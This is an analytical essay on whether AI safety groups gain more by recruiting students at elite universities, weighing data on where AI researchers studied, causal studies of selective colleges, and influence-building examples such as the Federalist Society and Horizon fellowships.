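But fewer Chinese researchers now seem to go to America in the first place. In 2019, 37% of top-tier researchers with Chinese first degrees were at Chinese institutions. City AM puts the share at nearly 70% for 2025 and reports that around three-fifths had stayed in China for further study. An AI safety group at an American graduate school can probably reach a smaller share of the world's machine learning researchers today than it could in 2019.

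### Staff at leading laboratories

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American observers with its R1 model in January 2025. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people who wrote its first five papers. They found records for 211 of the 223 authors in OpenAlex, a database of research papers, and institutions for 201. Of those 201 authors, 111 (55%) had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American institution at some point. Peking University had 20 of the authors and Tsinghua had 16.

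These affiliations are mostly useful for following careers, and they don't separate first degrees from doctorates. Someone who studied abroad without publishing anything there could look as if they had never left China. The data probably also makes the group look more international than it is. The American institutions include Pfizer, a cancer hospital and a children's hospital, where language-model researchers are unlikely to have worked, so OpenAlex may have merged some DeepSeek authors with other scientists of the same name. Not all of the authors were researchers. Of the 197 people on the paper for DeepSeek's V3 model, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance.

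The main result held up in the Hoover Institution's (2026) update, which covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

The available counts for OpenAI come from commercial trackers of online profiles. Mortensen (2024), writing for a software company's blog, listed the universities that had produced the most OpenAI employees.

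| University | OpenAI employees | Share | On CEA's 2021 list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 192 | 13.0% | Yes |
| Berkeley | 167 | 11.3% | Yes |
| MIT | 107 | 7.2% | Yes |
| Carnegie Mellon | 89 | 6.0% | No |
| Harvard | 71 | 4.8% | Yes |
| UCLA | 62 | 4.2% | No |
| Southern California | 46 | 3.1% | No |
| Washington | 42 | 2.8% | No |
| New York University | 41 | 2.8% | No |
| Oxford | 40 | 2.7% | Yes |

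The percentages imply a total of about 1,480 people. Those who attended Stanford, Berkeley, MIT, Harvard or Oxford make up at most 39% of the total, and less if some attended more than one. The count appears to include all staff, even those in marketing and administration, and to combine all degree levels.

Later rankings put the same universities at the top. Briefly's *New ranking* describes a chart with Stanford well ahead of Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) reports that the ten universities supplying the most people to build OpenAI's language models are all American. No Chinese university is among them, although half of the field's leading researchers began in China. One possible reason is that a list that mixes degrees can count a researcher who went from Tsinghua to a doctorate at Stanford towards Stanford's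 total, which may hide where many of the staff were undergraduates. OpenAI is also an American company and may hire more people who are already nearby.

The preference for famous universities may be weakening. In *Hire from these 9 AI-vy League companies, not Ivy League schools*, the investment firm SignalFire claims that the share of AI hires who come from top universities or have doctorates has fallen significantly since a peak in 2015. It advises employers to look instead for people who have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies. Employers who follow this advice will still rely on universities to some extent, because those companies used degrees in their own hiring.

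### Alignment researchers

Comparable counts for alignment are harder to find, and much of the available data covers degree levels or current employers. MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from late 2021 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 40% reported a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate.

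A ranking of doctoral universities would therefore leave out four-fifths of these alumni. Some were probably still studying, since 48% of the 63 participants in the winter 2023–24 round were working towards a degree. Even so, undergraduate universities are probably a better guide to where researchers come from in alignment than in older fields, where nearly everyone has a doctorate.

Counting conference authors, as MacroPolo did, would also miss much alignment research. Of the MATS alumni, 68% had published alignment research, and the most common kind of publication was a post on the web forum LessWrong. A conference count would favour people with academic training and supervisors who know how to get a paper accepted.

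MATS has more recent data on its applicants. For its summer 2026 round, it replaced separate selection by each research group with a central, partly blinded review. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026) examines the results by gender and race. Comparing applicants from famous and less famous universities in the same way could help show how much a university's name affects selection, particularly if reviewers couldn't see it in the 2026 round.

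Studies of published papers record where alignment researchers work, not where they studied, and a professor at an elite university may have taken their first degree elsewhere. In *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science PhD students mapped co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Elite universities were the most central institutions, meaning they had many links to other well-connected institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had produced the most papers but were less central, because their staff wrote more often with one another. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* similarly lists Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the largest producers of AI safety articles.

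### Shares and chances

The 13% figure is the share of OpenAI employees who studied at Stanford, not a Stanford student's chance of working at OpenAI. To work out that chance, you would also need to know how many people had studied at Stanford.

The share of leading figures who attended elite universities can be far larger than the share of elite-university students who become leading figures. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted the equivalent of 489 full-time staff at organisations doing non-technical AI safety work, such as policy and governance. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of them are leading figures and 25 of those 50 took their first degrees at the Ivy League universities, MIT or Stanford. These ten universities take about 17,500 new students a year, or 350,000 over twenty years. In this example, they supplied half of the leading figures, but only one in 14,000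 of their students became one.

If the other 25 came from the rest of America's universities, which took 28 million students over the same period, the rate there would be one in 1.12 million. A student at one of the ten would be 80 times as likely to become a leading figure, but the chance would still be only about one in 14,000.

That factor of 80 combines how able the students are with how likely an able student is to hear about the field and join it, so it doesn't by itself show how much recruiting at the ten universities would achieve. Suppose one student out of 14,000 went into the field and became a leading figure. Perhaps 100 of the 14,000 could have done so, or perhaps only ten. The rate is the same either way, but a new group that raises each able student's chance of joining by ten percentage points would add ten leading figures in the first case and one in the second.

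The factor of 80 depends partly on where groups already existed, as does the survey CEA cited on the impact of different groups. A funder who attributed the whole factor to talent would keep paying for groups at the same universities, and the next count of leading researchers would seem to confirm that choice.

### Where researchers came from and where groups were funded

CEA's 2021 list matches the OpenAI figures fairly well, considering that CEA drew it up mainly with influence in mind. It included five of the ten universities in the table and four of the next five (Caltech, Yale, Princeton and Columbia, but not Illinois). The most obvious omission was Carnegie Mellon, which has more alumni at OpenAI than Harvard does, though Open Philanthropy later supported organisers there. Georgetown, Swarthmore and LSE were on CEA's list but aren't among the fifteen, although Swarthmore is so small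 that its absence means little.

Individual careers also show that a short list of universities can miss leading researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took his degree at Brown, according to *Brown University*, a page in an online directory of AI researchers. Brown wasn't on either of CEA's lists, though Open Philanthropy supported organisers there. Because Brown is an Ivy League university, his case counts against a very narrow strategy but not against elite recruitment in general.

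DeepSeek is a better counterexample. Its 49 authors with American affiliations had been at 65 American institutions, none of which had more than three. Stanford had two, Berkeley had one, and Harvard and MIT had none. Even if some of these records belong to other people with the same names, groups at the most heavily funded American campuses would have met very few of DeepSeek's staff.

The gap between where researchers come from and where groups were funded is widest for China, whose mainland universities were on neither of CEA's lists. The Emerging Technology Observatory finds that Chinese authors make up a smaller share of AI safety research than of AI research overall, at least among papers with English titles or abstracts, though China still comes second to the United States in safety research. AI safety recruiters might argue that machine learning in general is therefore the wrong comparison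 for them, but China's lower share in safety could partly reflect how little recruitment there has been.

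## Does attending a selective university cause later achievement?

Leading researchers' degrees show where they studied, but not whether they would have done as well elsewhere. If they would have, finding an able student at Ohio State is as valuable as finding an equally able one at Harvard. If Harvard gives its students skills, contacts or a better first job, the Harvard student may achieve more, but able students at other universities would then be more promising than their universities' records suggest.

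Economists have mostly studied earnings, because tax records make them easy to track. Comparing graduates who had similar grades and test scores removes part of the selection effect, but admissions officers also read essays and teachers' letters, which researchers rarely see.

### Students with the same offers

In 2002, Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger used admissions decisions to compare similar students who attended different colleges. If Princeton and Penn State both admit the same two students, and one goes to each, the students are probably alike even in ways that test scores miss. Dale and Krueger grouped students who had applied to similarly selective colleges with similar results, then compared earnings within each group. They also tried a simpler method, which adjusted for the average test score at the colleges where each student had applied, because applying to a selective college shows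 some ambition even if the student is rejected.

Dale and Krueger first studied the 1995 earnings of people who had entered college in 1976. *Estimating the Effects of College Characteristics over the Career* (Dale and Krueger, 2014) followed that group until 2007 and added people who had entered in 1989. With the usual adjustments for grades and test scores, graduates of more selective colleges earned considerably more. Once Dale and Krueger also adjusted for where people had applied, this advantage generally fell to about zero. In a 2011 version of the study, however, they reported that it remained large for Black and Hispanic students and for those whose parents had less education.

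The method's accuracy depends on why some students turn down Princeton. If they tend to expect to do well wherever they go, and so see no reason to pay more, the comparison will understate what Princeton adds.

### Admission cutoffs

Some public universities admit nearly everyone above a cutoff score and few people below it. Applicants just above the cutoff are very similar to those just below, so a sudden jump in later earnings at the cutoff probably comes from admission. Because not everyone above the cutoff enrols, researchers divide the jump in earnings by the jump in enrolment. If scoring above the cutoff raised enrolment by 40 percentage points and average earnings by 8%, the effect of enrolling would be about 20%.

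Mark Hoekstra applied this method to a state's flagship, its most selective public university, in *The Effect of Attending the Flagship State University on Earnings* (2009). He found that attending raised white men's earnings by about 20% at ages 28 to 33.

Cutoff studies of much less selective universities have found similar gains. Chalkbeat's *Who should go to college?* describes Seth Zimmerman's study of Florida International University, which gave applicants a large advantage if their school grades averaged above 3.0. Those who just got in earned 22% more about a decade later than those who just missed. Their SAT scores were at only the 21st percentile of students planning to go to college, and many of them would not otherwise have attended a four-year college. Going to a four-year college instead of none is a much bigger change than going to Harvard instead of Michigan, so the study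 is weak evidence about whether Harvard students are worth more to a recruiter.

Selective high schools offer a closer test of the effect of able classmates. In *The Elite Illusion* (2014), Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Joshua Angrist and Parag Pathak studied public schools in Boston and New York that admit pupils by exam, including Boston Latin and Stuyvesant. Pupils who just cleared a school's cutoff had much higher-achieving classmates than those who just missed it, but their later test scores were hardly any better and they didn't go on to noticeably more selective colleges. These schools' impressive results seem to come mainly from whom they admit.

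All these studies describe people near an admissions cutoff. The students who matter most to the heavy-tail argument are probably far above it, and an exceptional mathematician might gain more from Stuyvesant than a pupil who barely got in does.

### Using waiting lists as an experiment

Ivy-Plus colleges don't admit applicants by a fixed score, so researchers can't compare those on either side of a cutoff. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026) uses waiting lists instead, and links several colleges' admissions files to tax records and test scores. A 2023 working paper explains the method in detail.

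Colleges admit students from their waiting lists when fewer students accept offers than expected. The colleges in the study put about 10% of applicants on the list and later admitted about 3% of those. The choice could depend on whether the orchestra needed a particular instrument or the class had too few students from some region. If so, the students admitted from the list and those rejected were equally promising, and any later difference between them came from where they studied.

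Chetty and colleagues checked this by comparing other Ivy-Plus colleges' decisions on the same applicants. An applicant whom one college admitted in the ordinary way had about a 50% chance of getting into another, compared with less than 10% for an applicant it rejected outright, so the colleges were clearly looking for similar qualities. But applicants admitted from one college's waiting list were no more likely to get into the other college than the rest of the list. If the first college had been picking the better students from its list, the second should have preferred them too.

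The check would miss a quality that only one of the colleges valued. If one college took the best mathematicians from its list while the other looked for artists, their decisions would be unrelated, even though the first college's choices were far from random. Chetty and colleagues couldn't rule this out completely, but they found that the observable qualities associated with later success helped applicants at both colleges.

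Students admitted from the waiting list had slightly lower test scores, on average, than those who weren't. Colleges were also more likely to admit children of alumni and children from the richest 1% of families from the list. Excluding these applicants, along with recruited athletes, made little difference to the results.

Many students not admitted from one Ivy-Plus waiting list go to another Ivy-Plus college, so a simple comparison would understate the effect. Chetty and colleagues therefore estimated how the benefit of admission varied with students' likely alternatives. Students whose alternatives were as good as an Ivy-Plus college gained almost nothing, and those with weaker alternatives gained more. They used this pattern to estimate the effect of attending an average Ivy-Plus college instead of an average state flagship. In a post excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *David J. Deming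 now has a Substack* (2023), Deming described the comparison as one between Harvard, where he works, and Ohio State, where he studied.

The flagships in the 2023 version included Berkeley, UCLA and Michigan. AI safety recruiters usually count Berkeley as an elite university, but here it is one of the flagships that elite universities are compared with. The results therefore give no reason to prefer a Berkeley student to an equally able student at another flagship.

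### Effects on careers

In the latest version, attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of a flagship makes a student 50% more likely to reach the top 1% of earners. It also nearly doubles the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost triples the chance of working at a prestigious firm. In the 2023 version, which also gives the underlying percentages, the increase for the top 1% was 60%, and people still often quote that number.

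| Outcome | Estimate for the same students at a flagship | Ivy-Plus students |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of reaching the top 1% of earners | 10.4% | 15.0% |
| At an elite graduate school at 28 | 6.2% | 11.7% |
| Working at an elite firm | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| Working at a prestigious firm | 8.0% | 24.5% |

The first row shows a rise of only 44% because it uses a different measure from the headline figure. Few of the students were old enough to have earnings data at 33, so the estimate from observed earnings was imprecise. To include more people, Chetty and colleagues predicted later earnings from each person's employer or graduate school at 25. This assumes that an Ivy-Plus graduate and a flagship graduate at the same firm have the same prospects.

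"Elite" firms are those that employ unusually many Ivy-Plus graduates compared with flagship graduates. "Prestigious" firms are those that still do so after allowing for how well they pay, and they include hospitals and universities as well as consulting firms. These definitions are a little circular, since they partly measure whether Ivy-Plus students work where other Ivy-Plus students work, although the study left out each student's own college when classifying firms. The graduate-school result is easier to interpret, and graduate school is closer to research.

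About 60% of the difference between Ivy-Plus and flagship students in attending elite graduate schools came from the colleges themselves, and 40% from selection. If the colleges' effect of 5.5 percentage points is 60% of the gap, the whole gap is about nine points, and the actual rate for flagship students is about 2.5%. Compared with that rate, the 11.7% rate for Ivy-Plus students would make them seem nearly five times as promising. If everyone had attended a flagship, the ratio would have been about two and a half to one.

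Individual academic records predicted success about as well as the type of college did. Among admitted or waitlisted applicants, those with a high academic rating from the admissions office were 6.7 percentage points more likely to attend an elite graduate school, after adjusting for the college attended. Attending an Ivy-Plus college raised that likelihood by 5.5 points, though the study measured this effect at a slightly later age.

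### Why average earnings barely change

The same study found little effect on average earnings, as Dale and Krueger had. To check that the two results were compatible, Chetty and colleagues applied Dale and Krueger's method to their own data, comparing students who had the same offers but chose different colleges. The estimates were almost the same as those from the waiting lists. Students who chose an Ivy-Plus college were about four percentage points more likely to reach the top 1% of the income distribution, but their average position in it was hardly different.

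Dale and Krueger looked only at averages, perhaps because their sample was too small to study the very highest earners. They also measured a college's selectivity by its students' average test score, which poorly predicts how much a highly selective college adds to earnings.

When a few people earn enormous amounts, a college's effect on average earnings depends on how earnings are measured. Chetty and colleagues mainly used income rank, and also the logarithm of earnings. Suppose that five students in every hundred earn $2 million instead of $250,000 because of the college they attended. The average in dollars rises by $87,500 per student, but the average rank rises by less than a tenth of a percentile point, because someone earning $250,000 is already very close to the top 1%.

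This could reconcile the study with a figure from Horowitch (2026). *What an Ivy League Education Really Gets You* reports that attending an Ivy-Plus college raises average income ten years after graduation by $101,000. Average income can rise that much while income rank barely changes. Among people with similar test scores and family backgrounds, Ivy-Plus students were 1.4 times as likely as flagship students to be between the 99th and 99.5th percentiles of income, but nearly four times as likely to be in the top 0.01%. An effect confined to the very top still matters to anyone who thinks a few people will produce most of the value, even if the typical student gains nothing.

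It is less clear which students benefit. Slow Boring's *Harvard will never be an engine of social mobility* argues that rich students gain nothing from selective colleges because they already have the contacts. That fits Dale and Krueger's exceptions for less advantaged students. Chetty and colleagues, by contrast, found that attending an Ivy-Plus college raised the chance of reaching the top 1% by similar amounts for rich and poor students. Poorer students still gained more from being admitted, because they would otherwise have attended weaker colleges.

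The method also produces different results in different places. Mountjoy and Hickman compared students who had been admitted to the same public colleges in Texas and found almost no difference in later earnings between the colleges. Chetty and colleagues reproduced that result and couldn't explain why Texas was unusual.

### Peers, money and first jobs

Friedman now thinks fellow students are the main cause. He told Horowitch that living and working among so many ambitious people teaches students how to succeed in that kind of company. Research on roommates gives this some support. At Harvard in the 1920s and 1930s, students randomly assigned to richer roommates were more likely to join the upper class. The Boston and New York schools are evidence against it, since much stronger classmates there did almost nothing for pupils' test scores. Both results could be consistent with each other,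 because classmates may influence which jobs people want without making them better at mathematics.

Employers may also prefer graduates of famous universities. Friedman doubts that this explains much, because the earnings advantage grows with age, and a university's name should matter most for the first job. But a good first job can also lead to faster growth in earnings. By 25, students admitted from the waiting list were already at firms and graduate schools that sent more people to the top 1%. The advantage also grows after 25 partly because some people are still in graduate school at that age and earn little.

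Ivy-Plus colleges are also much richer. The most selective private colleges often spend well over $50,000 a year per student on teaching, according to *The most advantaged students attend the best-funded colleges*, Chalkbeat's report on Bleemer and Rothstein's *The Meritocratic Consensus and Stratification in Higher Education* (2026). Bleemer and Rothstein doubt that concentrating so much money on the students with the best school records is efficient. Some evidence suggests that more students could benefit from selective places than now get them. The Minneapolis Fed's *Opening the doors wider* (2026) describes an estimate that expanding selective public universities by 20% would raise workers' total earnings.

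These explanations have different consequences for recruiters. A research programme can give a student from Ohio State able colleagues, good mentors and money, but it would find it much harder to change how a consulting firm or a minister's office reacts to a Harvard degree.

### Research output

None of these studies followed students' publications. The best evidence on whether a prestigious university makes people better researchers comes from studies of professors.

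Way and colleagues, in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (2019), studied 2,453 early-career professors at the 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. They paired professors who had trained at similarly prestigious universities but worked at ones of different prestige, and vice versa. Professors at more prestigious departments went on to publish more. Where professors had earned their doctorates made little difference to how much they published, but it affected how often others cited them.

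The prestigious departments might have hired people who were going to be more productive, or kept only those who were. Way and colleagues found that the working environment predicted output better than selective hiring or retention did. But their comparison of pairs was not a true experiment, and a hiring committee may notice promise that doesn't appear in a publication record.

Zhang and colleagues studied 78,802 professors at 262 American universities in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (2022). They concluded that professors at prestigious universities publish more mostly because they have more funded graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, which lets them lead larger groups and put their names on more papers. If a professor with six group members publishes twelve papers a year and one with two members publishes four, both groups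 produce two papers per member. The advantage was largest in fields where people usually work in groups. It was small for papers that professors wrote without their group, and group members were not much more productive at prestigious universities than elsewhere.

Working in a large, well-funded group may therefore explain some of what looks like rare talent in the physicists' citation records. This also makes it more plausible that olympiad contestants from poor countries produced less mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same scores partly because they had worse places to work.

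These findings apply only loosely to undergraduates, who don't lead research groups and may never become professors. An MIT undergraduate may find it easier to join a good laboratory, but Zhang and colleagues give little reason to expect that working in a prestigious group would by itself make a junior member much more productive. Their finding that output depends heavily on a researcher's current conditions is more useful to recruiters. In AI safety, those conditions might include engineers and computing power as well as students, and people can get access to them after graduating from almost anywhere.

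### Equally able students at different universities

For research, an able student at Maryland is probably worth nearly as much as an equally able one at Harvard, provided both can later join a good research group. Attending an Ivy-Plus college helps people enter elite graduate schools, which may lead to better-staffed jobs. That route matters less in AI safety than in most sciences, since four-fifths of the alumni in MATS's survey had no doctorate. The case for recruiting researchers at Harvard therefore depends mostly on how many able students are there. A funder could also gain a lot by finding students elsewhere and paying for the mentors and resources they lack.

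The causal evidence supports the influence argument more strongly. Of two equally able students, the one at an Ivy-Plus college is about three times as likely to work at a firm that Chetty and colleagues call prestigious, and several of these firms often appear in the careers of senior federal officials. A recruiter who wants people in such positions has no need to know whether they got there through skill, friends or the name on a diploma.

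But those job offers also compete with jobs in AI safety. A graduate with a good chance of joining a leading consulting firm gives up more to work at a small nonprofit, so a student group may find it harder to change that person's plans. This matters less if the aim is to have sympathetic people inside powerful institutions.

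## Does recruiting students for future influence work?

The influence argument would still make sense if Harvard graduates were no better at research than anyone else. It assumes only that some of them will later hold power, and that what they learn about AI as students will affect how they use that power.

An extra researcher adds research, but the number of Senate seats is fixed at 100. A recruit who wins one takes it from somebody else, so the group's contribution is the difference between how the recruit votes and how that other person would have voted. A group can persuade someone who was going to win the seat anyway, which a reading group might manage. It can also help someone who already agrees with it to win, but that takes money, jobs and introductions, mostly after graduation.

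### Where leaders studied

In 2024, Jonathan Wai and colleagues published an American study of about 26,000 "extraordinary achievers" in 30 categories, including members of Congress, federal judges, Fortune 500 chief executives, Nobel and Pulitzer prize winners, and people who attended the World Economic Forum. More than half had attended one of 34 colleges, according to *Employers Should Drop Hiring Preferences for "Elite 34" Colleges* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The 34 are the Ivy League, other very selective private universities, leading liberal arts colleges and a few public flagships.

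AEI estimates that graduates of these colleges make up less than 1% of the population. That may be a little low, since 20 top universities alone have places for about 1.2% of each year's American school-leavers. Even if the figure were 2%, the 34 colleges would have more than 25 times their proportional share of achievers.

Someone who "attended" an elite university may have gone there for a law or business degree. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *In Elite College Admissions, Being Rich Is Its Own Affirmative Action* reports that the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges produced 10% of Fortune 500 chief executives. Big Think counts 41 Harvard graduates among them in 2022, or 8%. The second figure probably includes people who went to Harvard only for an MBA, since Harvard would otherwise account for most of the Ivy-Plus total. An undergraduate group would not have met them. The Ivy-Plus share is much higher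 in national politics and law, at a quarter of senators and three-quarters of Supreme Court justices.

*Where Did the Global Elite Go to School*, the Salas-Díaz and Young study that Big Think described, found that almost one in ten of the leaders and super-rich people it studied around the world had been to Harvard. However, it also found a preference for home universities, which varied in strength from place to place.

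*Elitist Britain 2025* (Holt-White, Latham et al., 2025), a report for the social mobility charity the Sutton Trust, gives similar figures for Britain. It found that 21% of people in the most powerful and prestigious jobs had attended Oxford or Cambridge, compared with less than 1% of the population.

| Position | Attended Oxbridge |
|---|---|
| Senior judges | 75% |
| Permanent secretaries, who run government departments | 66% |
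| Shadow cabinet | 56% |
| Diplomats | 44% |
| Cabinet | 39% |
| Senior think-tank staff | 37% |
| Junior ministers | 27% |
| Trade union leaders | 2% |

These shares are a poor guide to how often an organiser will meet a future minister. The cabinet's 39% is about 11 people. If each serves for three years, about four Oxbridge graduates join the cabinet annually. The two universities admit roughly 5,400 British undergraduates a year, so about one in 1,500 of them joins the cabinet. A group that met 200 students a year at random would meet a future cabinet minister every seven years or so. If it changed one mind in ten, it would take more than seventy years to persuade one future minister.

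Organisers could do better by seeking out students who are already active in politics. Admissions offices may have already done some of this selection. *Reflections on Wai and Colleagues' Historical Analysis of Time 100* (2019) points out that elite American colleges choose applicants partly for signs of leadership and for charisma at interview. But recruiting students for future influence looks far more practical when the aim is to reach future advisers, civil servants and congressional staff, because there are so many more of them.

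### Governors and state judges

The concentration is much weaker in American state government. *The Surprising Role of Public Universities in Forging America's Leaders* (Smarick, 2025) covers governors, legislative leaders, attorneys general, education chiefs and supreme court justices. The 49 governors with degrees came from 46 different colleges. In 22 states, no supreme court justice had attended an Ivy-Plus college as an undergraduate. Legislative leaders were seven times as likely to have attended a public flagship as an Ivy-Plus college.

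Smarick thinks other researchers overstate the influence of elite colleges because they count the positions that elite graduates care about. For example, Wai and colleagues included federal judges but not state supreme court justices. This is a fair criticism of the headline figure, but it doesn't show that a flagship student is more likely to end up in power, because flagships are much larger. If the fifty flagships admit 5,000 students each, they take about twelve times as many as the Ivy-Plus colleges. Even with seven times as many legislative leaders, flagship students would have somewhat worse odds of becoming one.

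Nearly half of the officials Smarick studied in California and Connecticut had attended Ivy-Plus colleges, but in 18 states none had. This matters for AI because legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in roughly the first half of 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Recruiters at Harvard and Stanford may reach a good number of the people who will regulate AI in California, where many of the companies are, but they will reach hardly any of those who will regulate it in Wyoming.

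### Who gains from elite connections

Two economics studies suggest that the students who gain most from an elite university are often those who arrived with connections. In *Elite Colleges and Upward Mobility to Top Jobs and Top Incomes*, Zimmerman (2019) studied the most selective business-focused degrees in Chile. The 1.8% of college students admitted to these degrees later held 41% of leadership positions at publicly traded companies. By comparing applicants on either side of the admissions cutoff, Zimmerman estimated that admission led students to hold 44% more leadership positions.

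If that increase applied to everyone admitted, and the number of positions were fixed, these students would have held about 28% of the positions without the increase. That is still about sixteen times their share of students, so most of the concentration would be due to which students the programmes admitted. As with other cutoff studies, though, the effect on the strongest applicants could differ.

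Men from expensive private schools accounted for all of the average gain, while women, and men with similar scores from other schools, gained nothing. Zimmerman also looked at how often pairs of former students led the same company, and the pattern suggested that friendships between classmates of similar background were an important cause of the gain.

In *Old Boys' Clubs and Upward Mobility Among the Educational Elite*, Michelman, Price and Zimmerman (2021) found that members of Harvard's exclusive student clubs between the wars later earned 32% more than other students. The clubs admitted almost no ethnic minorities and almost none of the students with the best academic records. Because Harvard's room assignments were partly random, the researchers could also test how living near high-status classmates affected students. It made those from private schools much more likely to join a club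 and go into finance. For everyone else, the effect was zero or negative.

An organiser looking for future financiers at Harvard in 1930 would have done best to go to the clubs, but would have met very few of its best scholars there. Both studies are about business and finance rather than government, and Harvard has changed a great deal, although the link between its clubs and finance lasted through the twentieth century. If government works at all similarly, recruiting for influence and recruiting for research require looking for different students on the same campus. A group that meets to read machine learning papers is probably reaching the students suited to research.

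### The Federalist Society

The Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, is probably the most successful American example of recruiting students to gain power later. Students at Yale and the University of Chicago founded it in 1982, when conservatives were badly outnumbered at the leading law schools. Chapters held debates, and the society later added branches for practising lawyers. A member could meet a sympathetic professor as a student, then get a clerkship with a sympathetic judge and a job in a Republican administration.

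Some of the Federalist Society's founders were working for Ronald Reagan's administration within a few years of starting it, and one of them, Lee Liberman Otis, helped choose judges for the first President Bush. In his first term, Donald Trump picked Supreme Court nominees from lists that Leonard Leo, a senior figure in the society, had helped draw up. All three of Trump's appointees voted to overturn *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, forty years after the society began.

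The political scientist Steven Teles, in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), attributes much of the Federalist Society's success to its restraint. It didn't bring lawsuits or take official positions, so libertarians and social conservatives could both belong. It invited prominent liberals to its debates, which drew audiences and gave members practice against good opponents. Its donors were willing to wait years for results that were hard to measure. Teles contrasts this with an earlier set of conservative law firms that achieved little, partly because they stayed too close to the businesses that funded them.

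Amanda Hollis-Brusky's *Ideas with Consequences* (2015) helps explain how Federalist Society members kept their convictions through long careers. The network gave judges legal arguments and an audience of friends and former colleagues who would notice if the judges changed their minds. This ongoing contact is a more believable explanation for lasting influence than a course taken at twenty. An AI safety group that loses touch with its members at graduation shouldn't expect the same result.

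AI safety also lacks most of the conditions that helped the society. Many law students who joined were already conservative and needed to meet like-minded people more than they needed persuading. Law has a clear career path from a few schools to the courts, one party wanted conservative judges, and federal judges serve for life. Officials who worry about AI have no such party behind them and may lose their jobs after the next election. The society also spread beyond a handful of elite campuses and now has chapters at more than 200 law schools.

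### Placing fellows in Washington

AI safety's closest equivalent to the society's career network is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy. It trains people with technical knowledge, mostly in AI or biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Congress, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay these fellows' salaries.

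Politico criticised the arrangement in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The three senators working most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said that fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on laws in which their funders had a stake, and pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Other critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from AI's present harms to the risk of extinction, or help large companies by promoting licences that small ones couldn't afford.

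Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied that anyone was acting for financial gain. Zwetsloot's denial of screening is in tension with a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said applicants needn't hold any particular worldview. Horizon listed the fellows and their placements on its own website, so Lazzaro (2023) went too far in *Fortune* by describing the influence as covert.

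Three years later, Congress was not following a single plan. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of representatives was still asking House leaders to act in September 2026. Many members now share the fears that Politico's critics dismissed. At a House roundtable in April, a Republican asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction", according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). But many of those present were reacting to Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model could break into major institutions. News like that probably explains more of the change in members' views than a few dozen fellows do, although an office with a knowledgeable fellow may be better prepared to respond.

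Export controls on advanced chips are a more specific test. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that by late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked in support of the controls. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted another fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Even if the fellow wrote the whole bill, Banks may have wanted one like it anyway.

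Fellows often stay in public life. Both fellows whose export-control work the Washington Examiner described received offers to remain in government. TechCongress, an older programme that doesn't specialise in AI safety, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. Its founder told Roll Call that two-thirds moved into public service or nonprofits (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026). Some of them would presumably have done so without the programme, since people who take a pay cut to work in Congress are already interested in public service.

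None of this is direct evidence for recruiting undergraduates. Horizon and TechCongress select people who already have expertise, and could do so even if no university groups existed. It would be useful to know how many Horizon fellows first took AI risk seriously because of a student group, and how many of those groups were at elite universities.

### Influence inside AI companies

People close to effective altruism have held powerful positions in the AI industry, but they got them mostly through money and personal ties, and campus recruiting played little obvious part. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy programme officer, Luke Muehlhauser, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president and had once shared a home with its chief executive.

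Formal power may also give less influence than it seems to. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included the former Open Philanthropy analyst Helen Toner, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. The board's stated complaint was about Altman's candour rather than safety, so this is an imperfect test, but it suggests that a few sympathetic directors are not enough when employees and investors want something else.

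### Ambition, timing and democracy

A group that promises access to power will attract people who want power. Joining the Federalist Society in 1982 probably made a law student less popular, so most early members must have believed in its ideas. Once membership helped people become judges, ambitious students had a reason to join regardless of their beliefs. AI safety groups face the same problem now that their members are starting to get jobs in the Senate. Organisers could look for students who have given something up for the cause, but poorer students are less able to afford such sacrifices.

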